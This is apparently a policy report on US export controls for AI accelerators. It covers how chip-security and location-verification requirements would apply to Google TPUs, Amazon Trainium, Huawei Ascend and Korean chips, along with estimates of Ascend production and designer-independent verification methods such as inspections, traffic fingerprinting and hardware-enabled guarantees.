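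Commerce's first rule on chip security mechanisms could be due in December 2027, about when the sales begin, but it could not require techniques developed after the Act becomes law. If Amazon finishes a location check for Trainium during 2027, Commerce probably could not make it a condition of the first exports, though Amazon could offer it voluntarily. Foreign buyers might have to accept on-site audits.

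#### TPU deals and Broadcom's part in them

TPU customers already operate on a scale comparable with that of Nvidia's customers. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million TPUs, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. If all million were TPU v7s, they would provide about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than three-quarters of the computing power Nvidia shipped in the last three months of that year. Anthropic is renting much of this capacity, so Google remains the operator of those chips.

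Broadcom sells some TPU racks directly to Anthropic, although Google designed the TPU. In December 2025 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that Anthropic had ordered $10 billion worth of the racks and then placed a further $11 billion order. The Chip Security Act would impose no requirements on these racks if they stay in the United States. If Anthropic sends some abroad, it could attest to them as a US-headquartered company, provided that it really controls their operation, repair and disposal. It might struggle to show this if it hires a data-center company to run them.

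The June amendment does not define "design", so Google and Broadcom, which share the design work, could each argue that the other is the designer. The amendment reduces this problem by letting Commerce decide who must act and demand information from both companies. For a TPU rack sold abroad, Commerce could make the exporter responsible for the check, ask Google for the public keys and firmware values, and ask Broadcom for the list of deliveries. The same division would work for Trainium, with Amazon providing the keys and its design partners providing the production records.

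When a chip is sold, the buyer gets the hardware, including any private key inside it, but the designer normally keeps control of the firmware and the records of which chips are genuine. A location check on a sold TPU would therefore still need Google's help, although Google could no longer send its own staff to look for the chip.

| Arrangement | Who controls the building | Who operates the chips | Who could attest |
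|---|---|---|---|
| TPU in Google's own data center | Google | Google | Google |
| Trainium in an AWS AI Factory | The customer | AWS | AWS, if Commerce accepts its control as secure |
| TPU racks bought by Anthropic | Anthropic or its data-center company | Anthropic or its data-center company | Anthropic, if it keeps enough control |
| Trainium systems sold from late 2027 | The buyer or its data-center company | Probably the buyer | The buyer, if it has a US headquarters or Commerce considers it reliable |

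### Whether cloud companies can vouch for themselves

There are good reasons to think that custom chips in their designers' own data centers pose little risk. A smuggler can resell an Nvidia GPU to almost any AI company, but a TPU works only with matching boards, networking and low-level software. A stray TPU would also be hard to connect to Google's network, where, according to Google Cloud, machines check that Google has certified each other's keys before they exchange traffic. Google and Amazon have a strong commercial reason to look after chips that customers are waiting to rent. A false attestation would also violate the Export Control Reform Act, and a willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison.

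The objection to these safeguards is that they work best when the company and the regulator want the same thing. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports on an independent review of Google's Private AI Compute, which Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work, which included an architecture review that covered the hardened TPU servers. They concluded that users would have a high level of protection from malicious insiders, but that Google as an organization could still get around the protections.

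According to Anderson and colleagues, a central system called Borg Prime checks each server's attestation and gives approved servers a token, which other servers accept as proof. Google could make Borg Prime issue a token to an altered server that copied users' data elsewhere. The consultants considered this power unavoidable because Google designs and builds the hardware that processes the data. They also had to take some things on trust. For example, they lacked permission to inspect certain internal systems, so Google showed them over a shared screen that a crashed program did not save its memory.

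The review was about privacy. An export auditor would have a big advantage because removing a TPU leaves one missing, while copying someone's data leaves the original in place. The auditor can count the TPUs in the building and get delivery records from Broadcom. Google would find it much harder to deceive an auditor who had the count and the records than one who saw only the results of Google's electronic checks.

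Amazon's evidence has a similar limit. Wilson reports that NCC Group reviewed Nitro in 2023 and affirmed all of Amazon's security claims, and that Amazon has since produced 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof for a new component that isolates virtual machines from each other. This work is impressive, but it doesn't show whether any accelerators are missing from a server.

Operator attestation seems reasonable for sites that Google or Amazon owns and runs, if Commerce also requires outside delivery records and some unannounced inspections. Without them, the attestation would show little more than what the company's managers believe. The remaining risk is mostly theft during transport or repair, which the companies have their own reasons to prevent. A company might still delay reporting a loss to avoid embarrassment or stricter rules, so Commerce should set reporting deadlines.

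The argument for letting cloud companies account for their own chips weakens considerably when the chips are in someone else's building, and little of it remains once they are sold. Complete TPU and Trainium systems would also be easier to resell than loose chips, because they would include many of the matching parts a thief would otherwise lack. Commerce could set stricter requirements for chips that are sold or housed elsewhere than for chips in their designers' own data centers. Without waiting for Commerce, Amazon could use its first Trainium sales contracts to require buyers abroad to admit auditors, return faulty boards and ask permission before moving a system.

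## Huawei's Ascend and other accelerators designed outside the United States

Google and Broadcom have to obey US law, so a regulator checking a TPU in Malaysia can demand the chip's public key from Google and delivery records from Broadcom. For an Ascend chip in Malaysia, Huawei holds the equivalent records in China. Huawei has been on the US Entity List since 2019 and has learned to manage without most US supplies, so the US government has little left to withhold if Huawei refuses to hand over the records.

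The Chip Security Act could still legally apply, because the foreign direct product rule makes most Ascends subject to US export controls. But only Huawei can sign firmware that responds to a location check. An Ascend can also travel from Shenzhen to Port Klang on a Chinese ship without a US exporter or customs officer seeing it, and most Ascends never leave China.

Chinese law would make cooperation risky even for a willing company. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official approval, which could well cover location replies sent to BIS. After BIS issued its May 2025 guidance on Ascend chips, China's Ministry of Commerce warned that anyone who helped carry out the US measures might be breaking Chinese law. A foreign company that breaks a contract because of another country's sanctions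 also risks heavy penalties under decrees China issued in 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). A Malaysian data center that ordered Ascends and then canceled because of the US guidance could face such a penalty.

### Ascend chips and their planned successors

In late 2026 Huawei is moving from the Ascend 910C to the 950 series, which has two versions. The 950PR is mainly for processing the prompt, the first stage of answering a request. The 950DT has faster memory and is for generating the answer and for training. The table below gives approximate TPP (total processing performance), calculated from Huawei's published speeds and, for the 910C, from the estimates given earlier.

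| Chip | Availability | Approximate TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | Since 2025 | 12,000 to 12,800 | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 8,000 | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 8,000 | 4.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 16,000 | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 32,000 | 2.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 56,000 | 14.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 112,000 | 38.4 TB/s |

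The figures for chips planned for 2027 and later come from the September 2026 roadmap in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Tom's Hardware). The figures for the 980 are preliminary. Every chip in the table is well above the 4,800 threshold for class 3A090.a.

The 950 is less powerful than the 910C on this measure because Huawei made it smaller. Epoch AI explains that the 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while the 950 has two of about 400 mm². Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC. The 950 depends much more on the Chinese foundry SMIC, whose process produces more defects, and smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect.

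Part of the growth after 2027 comes from arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, which is useful mainly for running already-trained models. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a keynote by one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, listed planned speeds for the 970 of 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 8,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. By September 2026, the 8-bit figure had fallen to 3,600 trillion and the 4-bit figure had risen to 14,000 trillion. The later chips' high TPP therefore somewhat overstates how useful they will be for training.

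Actual performance can also fall short of a chip's rated performance. By its specifications, the 910C has 76 to 81% of an H100's TPP, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed about 60% as well, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

### How many Ascends Huawei can make

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the scarcest part, Epoch AI works out how many chips each source of memory could support. The last column below is calculated from the chips' specifications.

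| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated units, 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably made in China | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 327,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

These come to about 867,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's total of 880,000. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in the same year, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% if Huawei's is at the top of its confidence interval and Nvidia's is at the bottom.

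The number of chips is less certain than this breakdown suggests. It agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but it is much higher than an earlier plan. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025) reported a target of up to 1.6 million *dies* for 2026, including enough for about 600,000 910Cs. At two dies per chip, that would be only 800,000 Ascends. Comparing estimates therefore requires checking whether each source counts dies or chips.

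Logic dies seem to be less of a constraint than memory. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and concluded that this was more than enough to meet large domestic demand.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, it could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output by then.

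### Large clusters, open software and mixed results in training

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 900 SuperPoD links up to 384 Ascend 910Cs so that they work much like one computer, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 GPUs. Xu said Huawei had deployed more than 300 of these systems by September 2025. A year later it had deployed more than 1,000, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). At full capacity, 1,000 systems would contain 384,000 chips.

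The next version, the Atlas 950, can link 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets. Epoch AI doubts that it will work as smoothly as people might expect from that number. In an Nvidia rack, every GPU can send data to any other at full speed. In the Atlas 950, data for a distant chip passes through links that many chips share, so performance depends on whether the software can keep most of the traffic between neighboring chips. Huawei doesn't publish the measurements needed to judge this.

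That software, CANN, is Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. Xu promised in 2025 to make most of it open source by the end of the year, and Huawei (2026) announced that it had. The open code could help an outside researcher write an inventory program for Ascend servers, or look for manufacturing differences like those that identify individual H200s. It would not give the researcher the chip's secret key or the ability to sign new firmware.

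Developers have had more success running models on Ascends than training them. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not get a training run to finish, according to Epoch AI. It now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

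Training on Ascends is possible, though. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend chips. Xu expects many Chinese developers to start training on the 950DT in 2027, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese laboratories still train largely on Nvidia chips.

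A US duty would also fail to reach Chinese designers other than Huawei. Cambricon, which has been on the Entity List since December 2022, sells accelerators to Chinese companies, and Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are increasing production of their own. These companies compete with Huawei for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will get 75% of the HBM made by CXMT, China's largest memory maker, in 2026 but only 65% in 2028.

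### Bids in Egypt and Malaysia

Huawei presented its SuperPoDs to foreign customers at the MWC trade fair in Barcelona in early 2026, but its best-known projects abroad are still bids and plans:

- **Egypt.** Huawei has offered to export 2,008 Ascends for AI data centers, according to Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*. They would amount to about 1,000 H100-equivalents if they were 950s, or 1,500 if they were 910Cs.
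- **Malaysia.** The government is leaning toward 910Cs for a state AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (US$494 million), according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. They did not know how many chips it would buy.
- **Latin America.** Huawei's regional cloud chief has said that the company is considering Ascends there, as reported by Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*.

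These plans may be delayed. On 17 September 2026 Xu told reporters that Huawei could not meet demand even in China and had no plan for a full expansion abroad. He said it supplies limited volumes to some countries with particularly strong demand, but didn't name them.

### Security features and the customers they protect

An Ascend may well be technically able to prove its identity. In 2024 Huawei researchers published a design called Ascend-CC for confidential computing, which protects data from whoever runs the server. The customer encrypts the model and the data before sending them, and the accelerator decrypts them in memory that the rest of the server cannot read. Attestation lets the customer confirm that the accelerator is running the intended model. The researchers tested the design with Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and reported little loss of speed.

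This is a research design, and its publication does not show that Huawei's commercial chips include it. In his 2025 keynote, Xu advertised confidential computing for the Kunpeng 950, Huawei's general-purpose processor, but did not mention it among the improvements in the Ascend 950.

If Huawei includes it, customers who don't trust the data center will benefit most. A bank, for example, could use it to keep a model secret from a cloud company's staff. The same encryption would make an investigation harder, because a Malaysian operator who wanted to help might not be able to see which model a customer was running.

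A foreign government that buys Ascends could still benefit from these features. Egypt could ask Huawei for each chip's public key before signing a contract for 2,008 chips, and later check for itself that all of them were still in the country. Huawei would have a commercial reason to agree because the request would come from a buyer. The United States would learn the results only if Egypt shared them.

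### Beijing's response to chip tracking

China's government has treated US tracking proposals as a security threat. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful GPU that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips and claimed that US experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied there was one.

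The Chip Security Act had been before Congress for less than three months, and no law required a tracking function in the H20, but the proposal gave Beijing a reason it could give publicly for questioning the chip. China's government also had an industrial reason to discourage purchases, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese accelerators. Xu has been equally open that Huawei aims for complete self-sufficiency in chips, so that nobody abroad can decide whether China may buy them.

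China is developing its own ways to track computing power, though its aim is to match customers with spare capacity. In May 2025 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a plan to connect public computing centers across the country, with standard identifiers for computing resources by 2026 and a largely connected national network by 2028. Chinese officials could learn a good deal from such a system about where accelerators are and how busy they are. But it does not check individual chips, and it gives foreign governments no access.

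China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require many providers of services to the public to register their algorithms. The regulator learns about the service from this registration, but not about the hardware it runs on. China does not appear to have a published rule requiring operators to prove where each accelerator is.

### Limits on chipmaking equipment

Washington can try to limit how many Ascend chips are made, and it doesn't need Huawei's cooperation to do so. Its export controls affect the foundries that make the processors, the supply of memory, and the machines used to manufacture processors and memory.

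The most important machines are lithography systems, which print circuits onto silicon with light. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch government blocked the first sale of one to China in 2019 under US pressure. Chinese foundries therefore make advanced chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, exposing each wafer several times. Only about 40% of the chips work, compared with the usual 80%, according to industry estimates in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. At that yield, a foundry needs twice as many wafers to make the same number of working chips.

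These controls have probably done more to limit Ascends than any other US measure. SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, and Epoch AI expects this gap to last through 2030. The controls have done much less to prevent stockpiling. Huawei allegedly obtained dies from TSMC through front companies, and Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted it in December 2024. Epoch AI calculates that this HBM was enough for 1 to 2 million Ascends.

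Smuggling could weaken the memory controls further, but not enough for Huawei to catch up. According to Epoch AI, if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese suppliers, it would need to spend over $40 billion, and its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. That would be about 11 million H100-equivalents, more than twelve times what Huawei is making in 2026. Huawei could have enough chips to train a powerful model even while falling further behind Nvidia.

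#### The Match Act

Congress may soon tighten the equipment controls through the Match Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026. It would press allies to adopt US restrictions on chipmaking tools and let the United States impose its own restrictions on foreign machines if they did not. The original bill gave allies 150 days, but Hindustan Times now reports eight months. Like the Chip Security Act, the Match Act was cleared for the final defense bill on 3 December 2026 but was not yet law.

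The clause on maintenance may matter more than the one on new sales. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but without ASML's maintenance, yields at Chinese plants would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. The original bill would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. Eastland reports that lawmakers have softened the ban to a requirement for US permission. The effect depends on how often officials grant it.

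Critics expect a ban to help Chinese toolmakers. Their share of equipment sales in China has already grown from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026, according to an estimate by the broker Bernstein published in Hindustan Times. If ASML's engineers left, a Chinese competitor might hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to study them. The Dutch government considers the bill's reach outside the United States unacceptable and wants to decide export controls itself, case by case.

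Both objections are serious, but they concern the longer term and relations with allies. The evidence on memory and yields suggests that tighter equipment controls would reduce the number of Ascend chips made over the next few years, though they would not help anyone find the chips that already exist.

### Warnings and deals with host countries

BIS's guidance of May 2025 warned foreign companies that using an Ascend could violate US rules. The warning at first seemed to work in Malaysia, where a deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Ascends that same month and her office withdrew the announcement a day later. By September 2026, however, the government was again considering Ascends and was evaluating the 910C, one of the models BIS had named. If Malaysia chose them, The Business Times writes, it would be the first foreign government known to have officially opted for Chinese accelerators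 over American ones.

If Malaysia goes ahead, BIS will have to decide whether to impose the penalties it threatened. Penalizing a friendly government's main AI project would hurt both sides, since Malaysia also has data centers full of American chips. Doing nothing would show other buyers that BIS is unlikely to enforce its warning.

In Egypt the State Department has chosen to compete instead. Stan reports that the department is putting together a rival bid with Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. This gives Egypt an alternative, which a warning alone does not, and chips from a US supplier could come with a location check or an audit from the start. The result is still unknown, and the approach could encourage other governments to invite a bid from Huawei to get a better American offer.

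The clearest success is in the United Arab Emirates. The AI company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment, including Huawei's, from its systems because it wanted technology that only the United States could offer. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 under an arrangement that the US and UAE governments supported. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting conditions.

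Such a deal works best before a country has bought many Ascends, and its wording needs to specify which chips it covers. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to notify the government before they export or transship advanced AI chips of US origin. This helps against the smuggling of Nvidia GPUs, but officials would not learn where Ascends go unless they explicitly extended the rule to Chinese-designed chips.

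### Whether tracking pushes buyers toward Huawei

Opponents of the Chip Security Act argue that foreign customers will buy from Huawei if American chips must be tracked. The former congressman who fears a repeat of the satellite rules makes a similar argument, and the Act's waiver for foreign competition reflects the same concern. In August 2025, shortly after the Chinese summons, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that building kill switches and backdoors into chips would damage trust in American technology.

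The summons is the best evidence for this view, since a mere proposal in Congress was enough for a foreign regulator to question Nvidia's products in public. But the government that issued it was already trying to replace American chips. Chinese companies have since moved toward Ascend chips, and Xu believes Huawei now outsells Nvidia in China, although he gave no data. US export bans and Beijing's own policy explain most of that shift, even without a tracking requirement.

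Huawei's limited supply is the strongest reply to the concern that tracking would drive buyers to its chips. If Huawei exported every Ascend it made in 2026, foreign buyers would get about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of what Nvidia is expected to ship. Exporting a tenth of them would replace less than 0.4% of Nvidia's shipments. A few government projects could switch, but the market as a whole could not, even if buyers objected to tracking.

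**Price** doesn't favor Huawei much either. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for an Nvidia B300:

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second, per dollar | 0.10 trillion | 0.34 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s |

So the Ascend is competitive for work that depends mostly on memory, such as generating text, but expensive for calculation. Huawei has raised the 950DT's price by 60%, according to The Straits Times. If Epoch AI's price figure predates the increase, the chip now costs about $32,000, and the B300 is ahead on both measures.

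Software also makes switching harder, because a company that has built its systems on CUDA would have to move them to CANN, test them again and retrain its engineers. A new state project with no existing software would have less of this work to do, which may be one reason Huawei's best-known bids are for such projects.

The argument for substitution is most plausible on **trust**. Some governments may not want US officials to know where their computers are. Malaysia's project is meant to give the country more control over its data, although The Business Times does not mention tracking as a reason for choosing Huawei. But a buyer worried about foreign influence would still have reason to worry with Huawei, because an Ascend also contains firmware that a foreign company controls, and several Western countries have excluded Huawei from their mobile networks for fear of Chinese government access.

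A customer who objects to location software might accept an annual count by an auditor, which the June 2026 amendment would allow. The Illinois company's reaction to Nvidia's tool suggests that some buyers may care more about getting a license or enough GPUs than about being checked.

Nvidia's decision of 30 November 2026 to require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the United States should provide better evidence. If tracking drives customers away, some should start canceling orders or asking Huawei for quotes in 2027. The effect of tracking would be hard to separate from that of the November export rule, which took effect less than two weeks before Nvidia's decision. Still, a few documented cases would be more useful than the predictions both sides have relied on so far.

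### Accelerators designed in allied countries

"Foreign-designed" also describes chips from companies that have every reason to cooperate with the United States. South Korea has two good examples.

FuriosaAI, a Seoul start-up, designs an accelerator called RNGD, which TSMC makes. The company gives its speed as 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second and its die area as 653 mm²:

TPP = 512 × 8 = 4,096

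performance density = 4,096 ÷ 653 ≈ 6.3

The chip's TPP is below 4,800, but its performance density is above 5.92, so on these figures it falls under 3A090.a. With a die only 40 mm² larger, it would fall under 3A090.b. Rebellions, another Korean start-up, has a more powerful chip, the Rebel-Quad, which Samsung makes. Its advertised speed of about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second gives a TPP of roughly 16,000, slightly more than an H100's.

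TSMC and Samsung, the foundries that make FuriosaAI's and Rebellions' chips, both use US equipment, so the chips are almost certainly subject to US export controls. Under the June amendment, a sale from South Korea to Malaysia would therefore need a chip security mechanism, as for an Ascend. But FuriosaAI and Rebellions depend on their foundries, which need to know whether BIS has approved or authorized the designer. BIS can raise the question of keys and signed firmware when a company applies for approval. Companies based in South Korea can also qualify as authorized designers.

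Verification could be a heavy burden for a small company, because Nvidia can spread the cost of a verification service over millions of GPUs, while a start-up may sell only a few thousand accelerators. But RNGD is an ordinary plug-in card that works in standard servers, so it would be easier to resell than a TPU. For such a company, Commerce could accept delivery records and on-site audits for the first generation and ask for a device key in the next one.

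Washington would probably get further by working with Seoul than by relying only on the foreign direct product rule. South Korea has its own export-control system and could put a similar duty on its chip designers, and Korean inspectors could do the checks. The Dutch reaction to the Match Act shows how an ally may respond when Washington sets the rules and a deadline by itself. A shared standard would also help Korean companies, because a customer in Malaysia could use the same procedure for an RNGD as for an Nvidia GPU.

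## Checks that need no help from the chip's designer

Huawei has much less reason to follow a shared standard than South Korean start-ups that depend on TSMC or Samsung, so a check on its Ascend chips may have to work without Huawei's keys or firmware. Researchers have proposed several such checks, mostly for a future agreement between rival states that would not trust each other's chipmakers. The same checks could cover TPUs in Malaysia or Ascends in Egypt. They rely on access to the data center, so the operator must agree to them, and usually the host government must too.

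Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, describe six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features inside the chips;
- taps that copy the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use;
- whistleblower programs;
- interviews with staff;
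- intelligence gathering by governments.

Security features inside the chips usually need the designer's help, but the other five layers can work without it. Whistleblower programs and interviews could begin soonest because they require no new technology. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers do much more work on them.

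### Inventories and inspections

The simplest check is to count the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that international inspectors visit data centers, count the accelerators and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start immediately, and the method works equally well for GPUs, TPUs and Ascends. But a government would have to let foreign inspectors into its most important data centers and let them leave cameras there.

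Inspectors also need a list to compare with their count. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would begin with a unique identity for each advanced chip and a registry, then add tracked deliveries and random audits. Special features inside the chips would come later. States without a certified system of AI regulation could not import advanced chips. This rule would give Malaysia a strong incentive to comply, but China a weaker one because it increasingly makes its own chips.

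A count shows that the chips are present, not what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart's answer is "compute accounting". The operator declares the jobs its chips ran, inspectors verify them, partly by running some of the work again, and both sides calculate how much computing time remains unexplained:

unexplained chip-hours = number of chips × hours available − chip-hours verified

Suppose a site has 10,000 accelerators and inspectors can verify 6.9 million of the 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The remaining 300,000 chip-hours are equivalent to about 417 chips for the whole month. Power sensors could help show whether chips were busy or idle during those hours.

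Rerunning a job requires a secure data center that both sides trust, and nobody has established one yet. The data center would probably also need the same kind of accelerator, because different chips round numbers differently and can produce slightly different results.

### Power use, cooling and undeclared sites

Electricity meters work for any chip, and data centers already have them. A long period of high power use suggests a large training run, but other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, can look similar. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings lead people to mistake other computing for training. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could identify a job if a government were trying to disguise it.

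Power and cooling equipment can also help to find undeclared data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 MW, enough power for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. Satellite detection requires nobody's consent, but it could easily miss a site with the 2,008 Ascends that Huawei has offered Egypt, which amount to at most 1,500 H100-equivalents.

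Sales records and other documents can help identify who owns AI chips. Using Epoch AI data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Researchers had located the buildings that house only 15% of the chips, although that search covered only large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that detecting hidden sites will be the first part of an agreement to fail, because small data centers resemble ordinary buildings.

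Small sites matter most if an agreement restricts running models as well as training them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor nearly all the relevant clusters to be confident.

### Recording or limiting network traffic

Inspectors could also monitor a data center's connections to the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway device for this purpose. It would work as follows:

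1. The device intercepts all the data that enters or leaves the data center.
2. It calculates a hash of the data, a short digital fingerprint that does not reveal the content, and sends the hash to the inspector.
3. The operator keeps the original data.
4. The inspector later chooses some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the hashes and the declared work.

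The sampling arithmetic is the same as for missing TPUs. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

The gateway would not stop a secret training run, but it would make it hard for the operator to take the resulting model out of the building unnoticed. It would work with any accelerator. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway is still a design, and it would work only if inspectors made sure that no other connection bypassed it.

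Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting traffic into and out of groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128, for example, could exchange data quickly with each other but have only a slow connection to the outside. That connection would be fast enough to send answers to users but too slow to train a large model efficiently across many groups. The limit would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code.

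This would disrupt some custom and foreign-designed chips, since Huawei's Atlas 900 links up to 384 Ascends and Google's TPU clusters can be much larger. Slow connections may also become less of an obstacle to training, as Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

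A more ambitious proposal is to add a monitoring device to each accelerator or group of accelerators. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

A FlexHEG has two main parts, a guarantee processor and a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor is a small computer between the accelerator and the rest of the data center. It monitors the data going in and out and signs statements about the work, for example that a training run stayed below an agreed number of operations. Inspectors can check these statements without seeing the model. The enclosure surrounds both the accelerator and the guarantee processor so that an operator cannot secretly interfere with either.

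For verification, the enclosure only needs to show whether somebody has tampered with it. To enforce rules on future use, it would also have to disable the accelerator, a feature that is harder to build and much more controversial. "Flexible" means that the parties can update the rules. An update could require approval from several governments, so that none of them could change the rules alone.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares several ways to add these parts. Building them into the accelerator would be the most secure but needs the designer's help. New firmware is quicker to add, but the maker of each component normally has to sign it. For existing hardware, Petrie and Aarne favor replacing or reprogramming the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data center. A guarantee processor there could work without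 details of the accelerator's internal design. Amazon already uses its own network cards in systems built around Nvidia GPUs, so replacing this part is practical for at least some operators.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside group could develop a working system for $10 million to $100 million. An enclosure that shows tampering could be ready in one to three years. The whole system could be in use in two to four years if it fits easily into existing data centers, so a project starting in early 2027 would reach that point between 2029 and 2031. Scher and Thiergart likewise think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then retrofit it.

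If designers had to build the system into new chips, it would take much longer:

1 to 4 years to change the designs + 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace older chips = 3.7 to 7.9 years

The replacement time comes from data on Nvidia's GPUs. Chinese companies that are short of chips may keep their Ascends in use for longer.

### Adapting the guarantee to each chip

A guarantee processor on the network card can monitor only the data that passes through the card. TPUs also exchange data directly with neighboring TPUs, and the Ascend chips in an Atlas 900 have their own fast links. Engineers would have to monitor these links too, or put the whole group of chips inside one enclosure.

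A large enclosure makes repairs difficult. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. An operator could open sealed racks less often by putting spare chips in each one. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be easier for Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, where the chips connect through central switches, than for Google's TPU grid, where one failed chip disrupts the paths between others.

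The guarantee processor also needs enough information to check what the accelerator is doing. Nvidia allows outside devices to read a GPU's memory directly. Another chip would need a similar interface, which might require help from its designer, such as Google, Amazon or Huawei. Engineers would then need to translate each chip's instructions into a common description of the work. Petrie and Aarne allow about four person-years for such translation tools, on top of about 20 to create the common description and the system that checks it.

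Retrofitting therefore needs less help from the designer, though perhaps still some. But it needs a lot of help from the operator, especially at Google and Amazon, whose data centers contain custom network equipment that would be expensive to replace.

### Feasibility ratings, and how far they depend on Nvidia

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research, while those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype. The last column below, which is not part of the taxonomy, is an assessment of whether each rating would also hold for a TPU or an Ascend.

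| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Does the rating depend on Nvidia? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Deployable now | No |
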